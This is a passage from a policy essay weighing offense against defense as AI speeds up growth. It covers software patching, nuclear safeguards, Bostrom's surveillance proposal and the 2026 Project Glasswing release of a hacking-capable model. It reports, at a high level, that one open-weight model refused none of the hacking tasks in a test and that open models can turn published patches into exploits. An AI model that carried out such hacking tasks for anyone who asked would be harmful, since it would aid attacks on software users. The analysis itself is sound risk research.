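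Two attacks in 2017 show the harm such delays can do. WannaCry, a program that locked up hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier. Hackers also stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, through a flaw the company had failed to repair on one old system. The Department of Homeland Security had warned Equifax about the flaw, and auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its updates.

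These organizations have mostly survived because attacks required scarce skilled labor. A criminal motivated by profit would not put $50,000 worth of work into breaking into a small company to earn $20,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's security is no worse than before. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost of attacks, let less skilled people carry them out and make culprits harder to identify. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments are already using AI tools in cyberattacks.

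The need to make a profit limits attackers even less when their goal is destruction. WannaCry's victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, while the attack caused about 16,000 times that much damage. An attacker who wanted only to cause damage would not have needed any ransom.

Murphy and Stone do not dispute the scaling model, but they point out that it assumes the defender responds when attackers invest more. If *A* rises while *D* stays the same, the attacker wins, even if the defender would have won had both grown. A trailing-edge organization could become richer and remain vulnerable until its first serious attack.

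Hendrycks and colleagues explain that power grids and water systems may go years or decades without software repairs, because operators cannot interrupt service, the developer has closed, or the equipment works only with an old version of the software. Economic growth could help operators eventually replace these systems, but the new equipment and backup capacity would cost far more than security software.

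*The Adversarial Discount* questions whether more investment would be enough even for a defender who responds in time. In the model, attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to learn how to evade the defender's AI. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, defines a ratio *R*. It is the rise in the chance of a breach from a little more attacking AI, divided by the fall from a little more defending AI. Below 1, the defender's next unit of investment does more than the attacker's. With one common form of the model, and before the attacker has adopted any AI:

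*R* = *α*(1 + *kd*)/*k* + *βd*

Here *d* is the defender's investment, *k* is its effectiveness, *α* is how much AI strengthens attacks, and *β* is how fast attackers learn to evade defenses. With *k* at 1 and both *α* and *β* at 0.5, the formula becomes *R* = 0.5 + *d*. The defender starts with a two-to-one advantage, loses it when *d* reaches 0.5, and has a 1.5-to-1 disadvantage when *d* reaches 1. This happens because attackers gain more from learning to evade defenses as the defender installs more of them.

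Defense still helps. If the attacker does nothing new, raising *d* to 1 cuts a 20 percent chance of a breach to 11 percent. But a defender's advantage at low spending is a poor guide to its advantage later. This pattern is almost the reverse of offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The two models can differ because they describe different defenses. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so a defender who keeps finding flaws may eventually run out of them. A system that detects intruders can lose its value when intruders change their behavior. Growth should therefore help defenders more when it pays for removing flaws than when it pays for catching people who exploit them.

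Bono's model also accounts for the number of *attack surfaces*, the separate systems that an attacker could try and a defender has to protect. A defender with a fixed ability to process warning signs can give each surface less attention when there are more of them. Information from one surface can make up for this by helping to protect the others. The table assumes that *R* would be 0.5 with a single surface and that neither side has yet invested in AI.

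| Surfaces | No information shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

If sharing is complete, the number of surfaces doesn't matter. Bono argues that organizations would also benefit from sharing warning signs with each other, but will do too little of it because it is a public good.

Bono adds that companies may spend *too much* on their own protection, since better security often just diverts attackers to another company. That seems to contradict the evidence on trailing-edge organizations. But attackers choose between targets mainly because they lack the time to attack them all. If AI removes that limit, a company is in danger regardless of what others spend on security, and private security spending becomes less wasteful than Bono suggests.

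### One large budget and many targets

A state has far more money than any group, yet it has to defend everything the group might attack. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, 7,000 times the total wealth of a group with $1 billion. If each of *T* targets needs *k* dollars of defense for every dollar *a* that the attacker could use against it, then:

required spending = *T* × *k* × *a*

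If *a* is $1 billion and *k* is 1, defending 100 targets would cost $100 billion, or 1.4 percent of a year's federal spending. Defending 1,000 would cost 14 percent, and defending 10,000 would cost $10 trillion, more than the government spends in a year. If the group and the government both became ten times richer, these percentages would stay the same.

The calculation changes if protection saturates, meaning that a fixed amount of spending protects a target completely, however much the attacker spends. If that amount is $10 million, protecting 10,000 targets would cost $100 billion, or 1.4 percent of federal spending. If federal spending grew tenfold, the share would fall to 0.14 percent. Whether growth favors the defender therefore depends less on the size of the two budgets than on whether any amount of spending can protect a target completely.

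The same reasoning shows why the ratio for success can mislead. If the world spent $660 billion on respirators and an attacker needed $10 million to defeat them, the ratio would be 66,000, an enormous advantage for offense. But if the respirators prevented a pandemic, the world could easily afford them. The same respirators would also work against every other attacker, so the cost would not rise as more actors became capable of attacking.

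States can leave unimportant targets undefended, keep mobile forces for emergencies, or look for the attackers instead of guarding every target. A state's advantage could shrink, though, if AI wealth went mostly to a few people or companies and the state could not tax it.

### Can investment make defense win?

Supporters of *defensive acceleration* think societies should invest heavily in technologies that favor the defender, so that protection is ready before the dangers arrive. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed the best-known version of the idea. OpenAI has a biodefense program with the same aim, and Amodei writes that attack has the advantage in biology today but better technology might change this. The approach is also attractive because it is easier to give people vaccines and better software than to stop everyone in the world from misusing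 a widely available technology.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defense because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to develop than to defend against. They would rather build the ability to halt dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar distinction between attack and defense, and would spread technologies that favor defense as widely as possible but restrict AI systems that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

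The costs above suggest that this pessimism is excessive for airborne pandemics, at least if lamps and masks work as well in daily life as in tests. It is more convincing for infrastructure that is hard to repair, and most convincing for large nuclear arsenals. Governments can restrict some technologies and also buy respirators.

The blog The Course Correct objects to the idea of a single balance that technology could shift toward defense, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. In its hypothetical example, one country must spend $3 to overcome each $1 of its rival's defense, while the rival can overcome $6 of the country's defense with $1. Multiplying the two ratios of attack to defense spending gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. A result below 1 means that both countries do relatively better by attacking, even though the first country is bad at it.

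The country then builds walls that force its rival to spend $1 on attack for each $1 spent on defense. The product rises to 3, and both countries now have reason not to attack. But a third country has secretly stockpiled biological weapons, which it has never used because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that fear and make a biological attack more likely. An alliance with the third country might have been cheaper and safer.

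The example shows that a defense can backfire, but not that this happens often. It is most relevant to states, because real missile shields raise the same problem. The blog includes the caveat that it makes sense to treat one side as always the defender in cases like a lone bioterrorist. Treaties and threats would not stop a member of the apocalyptic residual, so protection against such a person has to work without them.

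## What monitoring costs, and where it fails

Monitoring can stop a weapons program before anyone has to defend against the finished weapon. It can even work against the apocalyptic residual, whom threats do not deter, as long as somebody notices the program in time and can intervene. Suppose monitors have a chance *q* of discovering a program in any given year and the program takes *T* years. Then:

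chance of discovery before completion = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

If *q*, the chance of discovering a program in any given year, is 20 percent, monitors would discover a 17-year program 98 percent of the time. That is about the average length of the later nuclear programs that succeeded. Monitors would discover a three-year program, such as the Manhattan Project, 49 percent of the time, and a six-month program only 11 percent of the time. If AI and robots shortened a program from three years to six months, monitoring would have to become faster as well as cheaper, because *q* would have to rise to 74 percent to keep the same chance of discovery.

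### The price of nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks, called *safeguards*, cost very little. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million (roughly $200 million) a year to nuclear verification. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. Dividing the annual budget by that number of sites gives about €130,000 (roughly $150,000) per site, for an average of just over two activities a year.

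The budget leaves out major equipment purchases, voluntary contributions and what governments spend on their own records, so the full cost is higher. But $200 million is one 600,000th of world output, or about two cents per person. Repeating the Manhattan Project would cost $35 billion, enough to pay for 175 years of safeguards. Amazon spends $200 million on capital investment every eight hours.

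Safeguards are cheap because nuclear weapons need rare materials that few places handle, so inspectors can ignore nearly all of the world's factories. Governments also declare their sites and stocks, so inspectors mostly check these declarations instead of searching whole countries. Much of the monitoring between visits relies on equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

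A list of declared sites is much less useful for finding undeclared sites than for monitoring the declared ones. The IAEA has concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran belonged to a structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. It still cannot tell whether nuclear material from those locations remains outside safeguards. A private group would declare nothing, so inspectors could detect it only indirectly, for example if material went missing from a declared site.

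### Frozen budgets and closed gates

Governments have frozen spending on safeguards, although it should rise with world output if richer societies buy more safety. The agency proposed a budget that kept up with prices, but its members agreed on the same number of euros as in 2025. G-77 (2026), a statement on behalf of a large group of developing countries, points out that the freeze amounts to another 3.8 percent reduction in 2027. Over two years, the budget loses about 7 percent of its purchasing power, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. If world output grew by 30 percent a year and the freeze continued, the budget's share of output would fall 14-fold in ten years.

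Members also pay late. The United States and China owe 45 percent of the agency's annual budget between them, and both have increasingly missed their deadlines, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. In June, the European Union expressed alarm in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The sums are tiny for these governments, so further economic growth would not solve the problem.

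More money would not have solved the agency's problem in Iran either. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with three other governments, puts the missing stock at 440 kilograms and says the agency could draw no conclusion about it for 2025. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under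 threat* (2026).

Monitoring was useful in Iran, since governments know how much uranium is missing only because inspectors had measured it earlier. But force can undermine monitoring. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and it also made inspectors lose track of the uranium. North Korea has kept inspectors out for much longer, and the agency still pays to stay ready to return.

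### The High-tech Panopticon

Safeguards would do little against a weapon that anyone could make from common materials. For that case, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an 18th-century prison design that let one guard watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as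 a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For today's 8.25 billion people, that is about $1.16 trillion a year, or 0.96 percent of world output of about $120 trillion at market exchange rates. At *purchasing-power parity*, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output is more than $200 trillion and the share is a little over half a percent.

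The claim was weaker when Bostrom published it in 2019. The world then had about 7.7 billion people and an output of roughly $88 trillion at market rates, or $135 trillion at purchasing-power parity. Monitoring everyone would have taken 1.2 percent of output at market rates and 0.8 percent at purchasing-power parity, so only the second measure supported the claim. Much of the change since then is due to inflation. The $140 per person in 2019 is about $185 at today's prices, which would raise the share at market rates to about 1.3 percent. Market rates are the better measure for cameras and chips, which cost about the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

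The table compares the Panopticon with safeguards and with a hypothetical system that gives each of a million industrial sites the same attention a nuclear site gets.

| System | Coverage | Cost per year | Share of world output at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | about 1,300 sites | $0.2 billion | 0.0002% |
| Similar checks on other industry | 1 million sites | $150 billion | 0.13% |
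| High-tech Panopticon at $140 a person | 8.25 billion people | $1,160 billion | 0.96% |

Universal monitoring would cost almost 6,000 times as much as safeguards, but the world could afford it at this price. Bostrom thinks it might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would remove much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. Those savings depend on the system working as intended. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate, and allows 38 cents a day for the tag, data transmission, storage, analysis and all the staff.

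### How AI changes the price

Human reviewers could not watch everyone at this price. Following one person for 16 waking hours a day takes 5,840 hours a year. Even at $5 an hour, that would cost about $29,000, roughly 200 times Bostrom's budget per person. AI could review the recordings first, so that people look only at the few it flags.

The price of that review could fall quickly. If it now costs $10,000 per person per year (an invented figure), it would drop to $140 in about 20 months at the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured, or in just under four years at a threefold yearly fall. Neither rate is for interpreting video, whose price may fall at a different speed. Tags, networks and data storage are physical goods, so they will probably get cheaper more slowly.

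AI would save much less on the safeguards that already exist. Information analysis accounts for €14.4 million of the agency's verification budget, or about 8 percent, so making it free would hardly lower the total. But AI could let the agency analyze far more satellite images and trade records for the same money, which would help it look for undeclared sites, though inspectors would still need a government's permission to enter them.

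Whether the cost of monitoring falls as fast as the cost of building weapons plants depends on which kind of AI progress comes first. Universal monitoring consists largely of interpreting information, so a technology explosion should make it cheaper well before large weapons plants become cheap. An industrial explosion would shrink that advantage, because robots could also build the plants.

Economic growth would make it easier to pay for monitoring people, because population grows much more slowly than output. After ten years of 30 percent growth, a Panopticon that still cost $1.16 trillion would take only 0.07 percent of output. But robots would do much of the work by then, so monitors would have to watch machines as well as people. If the number of machines grew as fast as the economy and the cost of monitoring each one stayed the same, monitoring machines would take a constant share of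 output.

### Eight million false alarms

A cheap and accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is very rare. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would find 990 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, so about one flagged person in 8,000 would be a plotter.

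If the detector checked everyone once a day and its errors were independent, an innocent person would come under suspicion about once every three years. At ten minutes per alarm, checking these alarms would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour days. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $10 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the Panopticon's budget. The greater burden would fall on the people under suspicion, especially if officers questioned or arrested them.

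Further AI reviews could remove most of the false alarms if the mistakes in each review were independent of earlier ones. The table starts with a single screening of the world's population and assumes that every later review is equally accurate.

| Stage | Innocent people still flagged | Plotters still flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 8 million | 990 | 0.01% |
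| Second review, independent errors | 8,000 | 980 | 11% |
| Third review, independent errors | 8 | 970 | 99% |
| Third review, if a tenth of the false alarms look guilty every time | 800,000 | 970 | 0.1% |

The last row is more realistic, because reviewers who study the same recording tend to make the same mistakes. A chemist doing unusual but legal work may look suspicious to every AI system that reviews the recording. Clearing the chemist requires new evidence, such as an employer's records or a visit to the laboratory. AI could collect some of that evidence cheaply too, but only if the records exist and the monitors have access to them.

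Further review also cannot catch the ten plotters whom the first screening missed, and each stage misses a few more. Whether missing ten is acceptable depends on the weapon. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, ten people might destroy ten cities, while in "moderately easy bio-doom" one success would be enough to kill billions.

Nobody could be sure that the detector caught 99 percent of plotters, either. Plots of this kind are so rare that developers would have few real examples to test it on. Even if the detector caught all 20 plotters in a test, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent. That rate could also drop once plotters learned what the detector flags, as Bono's model of cyber defense suggests.

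False alarms matter especially because Bostrom discusses locking people up in advance. He imagines jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which would mean up to 99 innocent prisoners for every plotter. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing even a hundred innocent people per plotter. The first screening in the example flags about 80 times that many. The second review would meet the standard if errors were independent, since it would flag about eight innocent people per plotter, but with the repeated errors in the last row even the third review would not. Bostrom also mentions milder options, such as barring suspects from the necessary equipment or requiring tags only for people on a list of heightened concern.

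Monitoring fewer people works better if plotters are more common among them. Suppose 100,000 people have access to restricted equipment and ten of them are plotters. The same detector would catch about ten and wrongly flag 100, so about one in 11 flagged people would be a plotter. This is another reason safeguards and laboratory checks are more practical than universal surveillance when a weapon requires something rare.

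### Who monitors the monitors

A system that can stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop one from organizing against the government. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control everyone else and make people afraid to behave unusually. A world government could be worse still, because if a harmful ideology captured it, there would be no rival states that might show a better way. These dangers should be weighed against the risk of an attack. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 percent but added a 0.5 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny, it would do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad.

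One possible protection is to build the system in advance but leave most of its powers unused. Bostrom admits this would still be risky, because a later government could start using them. He also suggests *structured transparency*, in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. That would make abuse harder as long as the parties stayed independent.

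Governments that do the monitoring may also have weapons programs of their own. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program while serving as one of the three depositary governments for the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Its police had great power to watch Soviet citizens but no reason to stop a program their own government wanted. Domestic surveillance can therefore reduce the danger from private groups without reducing the danger from states. Bostrom thinks it might even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their people.

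International monitors are more independent, but they rely on the states they monitor for money and access. APLN describes late payments by the United States and China to the International Atomic Energy Agency as bullying that could give the two countries undue influence over the agency's priorities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both countries to keep their nuclear weapons.

States that refuse to take part leave another gap. If countries with 5 percent of the world's population stayed out of the Panopticon and plotters were spread evenly, about 50 of the 1,000 plotters would live beyond its reach, five times as many as the detector would miss. For a weapon that lets one person kill billions, Bostrom concludes that even one state's refusal would be unacceptable. Effective global governance could compel every state to join, and in his view a sufficiently dominant superpower could impose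 the system alone. But other nuclear powers would probably resist, and trying to force them could start the kind of war the system is meant to prevent.

### A small program in a large economy

Economic growth can also make a weapons program harder to notice. A $35 billion program spread over three years would cost about $12 billion a year, or 1.4 percent of what American companies now spend on data centers. If data center spending grew 14-fold, the share would fall to 0.1 percent. Monitors who looked only for unusually large construction projects would have little chance of finding the program.

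The million-site example in the table shows that the world could afford to inspect a great deal of ordinary industry. But inspectors would need a way to tell a weapons plant from a legitimate one. Nuclear material provides one because it is rare and measurable. A program without such a distinctive ingredient would look like thousands of legal businesses, and checking all of them would produce the same false alarms as checking people. Companies would also object to showing inspectors their trade secrets.

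Nuclear monitoring will also become harder if the nuclear industry expands. The IAEA already applies safeguards to a record amount of material and expects rapid growth, because governments have pledged to triple the world's nuclear power capacity. Tripling the number of sites at the present cost per site would raise the safeguards budget to about $600 million a year. That would still be a trivial share of world output, but the governments that just froze the budget would have to agree to pay it.

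### Bostrom's qualifications and Tabarrok's criticism

Bostrom explicitly offers no judgment on whether the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its dangers, though critics sometimes treat it as his recommendation. The paper does state that a general ability to survive easy weapons of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason for stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. The reason also applies only to acts that nearly everyone condemns, so it doesn't support policing ordinary crime or political opinions.

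Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and require suppliers to know their customers. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Bostrom warns that such measures would cover only some of the possible dangers and might not work forever.

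Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, thinks universal surveillance would be a bad idea even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. He argues that a government with total control would not need to stop pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might start one to keep its position. He also doubts that governments would use their powers wisely. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, for example, yet nearly every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. He doesn't think surveillance is necessary either, because cheap vaccines, protective equipment or drugs could also stop an engineered disease.

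Bostrom's defenders answer that a black ball is by definition a technology that devastates civilization by default, so a disease that masks could easily stop would not count. But this definition doesn't settle what governments should build. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection, so Tabarrok is right that surveillance is not the only way to close one. Their disagreement is about whether protection will be good enough, and whether a government strong enough to prevent every attack would be more dangerous than the attackers.

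Monitoring can also be limited to particular activities or to a period of unusual danger. Governments have sustained nuclear safeguards for decades, for example, without watching everyone. But Tabarrok's doubts apply even to this narrow system, because the governments that depend on it have let its funding fall behind inflation.

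## The interval before defenses are in place

A society that can afford a complete defense may still suffer a catastrophe before the defense is ready. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when technology declines so far that nobody can carry out the attack. If neither happens, the vulnerability is permanent, which Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons.

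The cost argument changes when the interval begins and ends. It begins when the first dangerous group can afford a program that governments already know how to run, since no new discovery is needed. It ends only after people have bought and installed protection, which can be later than when they could first afford it. The world could already pay for a respirator for every person, for example, but it hasn't bought them.

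### Ten years or two

The risk of catastrophe accumulates over the interval, just as a monitor's chance of discovering a program does. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the total risk is 18 percent over ten years and 4 percent over two. Both intervals end with the same defense in place, so a comparison of attack and defense after everyone has finished spending would miss this difference.

A short interval can be as dangerous as a long one if more actors become capable during it. The two-year interval would carry the same 18 percent risk if the yearly hazard were 9.6 percent. That would require roughly five times as many capable actors, each as likely to attack as before.

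### When faster growth shortens the interval

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of biological weapons, which advancing technology might make very effective until defenses expand enough to make them useless. Very fast growth would make this problem arise very suddenly.

Whether growth also ends the problem sooner depends on what the defenders are waiting for. Suppose that, at today's speed of progress, small groups will be able to carry out an attack in *A* years and research on a defense will take *R* years. After that, defenders need another *D* years for approval, construction and public consent. If all research becomes *v* times faster but *D* stays the same, then:

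interval = (*R* − *A*)/*v* + *D*

The table sets *A* at 20 years, *D* at four years and the yearly hazard at 2 percent. All these figures are invented.

| Speed of progress | Interval if the defense needs 26 years of research | Chance of catastrophe | Interval if it needs 12 years of research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 10 years | 18% | none (ready 4 years early) | 0% |
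| 5 times faster | 5.2 years | 10% | 2.4 years | 5% |
| 20 times faster | 4.3 years | 8% | 3.6 years | 7% |

Faster progress shortens the interval when research on the defense would otherwise finish after the attack became possible. When the defense would have been ready in time, faster progress creates an interval, because the attack becomes possible sooner while approval and construction take just as long. At very high speeds, the interval in both cases approaches *D*, or four years.

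Attackers may also have to build things, which gives defenders more time. If an attacker's plant took three years to build, about as long as the Manhattan Project's major effort, the four-year interval would shrink to one. Slow construction therefore protects society from programs that need large plants, but not from attacks that require almost no construction.

*D* might also shrink. Besides looser rules on building, Shulman expects cheap AI lawyers to speed up paperwork and AI advisers to help officials and voters adapt. But a country with light regulation can manufacture masks for the whole world more easily than it can install lamps in another country's schools or approve a vaccine there. Elections are especially hard to speed up. Shulman compares this to a British prime minister who took office in 1800 still governing today because the next election has not come around. A frightened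 public would also take longer to trust a vaccine than the minutes an AI might need to draft a vaccination law.

### The leaders' head start

Defenders may be able to start before the interval opens. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why by describing two effects of cheaper AI. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the best-funded developers also move ahead.

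The largest investors therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first. By the time others reach it, the leaders usually have something better, which they could have been using to prepare defenses. If all developers benefit equally from falling costs, the length of this head start is:

head start in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) / log(factor by which the cost falls each year)

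Fast progress shortens the warning time as well as the research. A leader with 100 times the follower's budget would be 4.2 years ahead if the cost fell threefold each year, but only 1.8 years ahead if it fell 13-fold. At the faster rate, the leader would need about 47,000 times the follower's budget to stay 4.2 years ahead.

A head start helps only if it lasts long enough for defenders to act and leaders notice the danger and use their advantage for defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who don't test rigorously may discover a dangerous capability only after many people have access to it. Leaders could also lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, because then extra investment no longer improves results and followers catch up.

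A head start also helps only if better resources can counter the capability. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is true of biotechnology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for something a weaker one had designed. Some specialized biological models also need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, used about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, so a huge budget may give no head start. Finally, the head start ends if a leader publishes a model's parameters or somebody steals them, because followers then don't have to train their own model.

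### Project Glasswing

Software security provided a real-world test in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and it wanted to use the time before others caught up. It added about 150 more organizations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

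Mythos Preview's lead depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead.

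The evidence on *finding* flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie less in finding flaws than in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

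For defenders, the more important gap is with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after releasing it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the lag between the best closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The institute later tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures general ability.

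| Source | Open-weight models | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | released January to September 2025 | hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | hacking | about 5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

The open models that catch up are often also cheaper. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Safeguards hardly slowed the open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a separate test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it received.

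The restricted release gave defenders about five to seven months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview by early fall. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became public on November 4, matched a modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5, on three simulated networks. Those networks are easier targets than a well-defended company, so it is uncertain when criminals could do equally well against real targets.

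### What defenders fixed in the time gained

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress had quickly come to depend less on finding flaws than on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000.

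The most critical count comes from the security company VulnCheck. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. The share fixed is 0.6 percent by the first count and 12 percent by the second, partly because the ledger's total includes many findings that nobody has checked.

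Both counts leave out much of the repair work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of VulnCheck's figures, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without those fixes being counted. Mozilla's work is more visible. Its Firefox 150 browser included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to the technology site devtake. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The organizations with the most engineers therefore seem to have gained the most from the head start, while volunteer maintainers received more reports than they could handle.

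Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that an open model could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Users are therefore exposed for a short time after each fix is published, and organizations that delay updates are exposed for much longer.

The months since open models caught up have been difficult but not catastrophic. Lambert describes overworked emergency responders and a wave of critical disclosures in October, which some called "Black October". Weeks earlier, he had written that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, speeding up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. He largely stands by that view but is now nervous. VulnCheck has identified attacks using only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that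 Anthropic is credited with finding.

We cannot tell from this record how much harm the head start prevented. Defenders may have used the time well, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to judge the results. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had already made the dispute over restricted access pointless. That argument is persuasive about permanent restriction, but temporary restriction still benefited a company that repaired its main products between April and the fall.

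### Why a patch is a poor guide to a vaccine

A short head start helps defenders more in software than almost anywhere else. A developer can test a repair on a computer and send copies to millions of users at almost no cost. A vaccine needs clinical trials and factories, and people have to agree to take it. A ventilation system or lamp has to go into each building separately. Even if AI designed these defenses in a day, most of the work would remain.

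In the earlier illustration, a head start of a few months would reduce the risk only slightly. If a defense takes four years to install and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, the chance of a catastrophe before the defense is ready is 7.8 percent. A six-month head start reduces that to 6.8 percent. With the same head start, a software patch that takes two months to write and install would be ready before the period of risk began.

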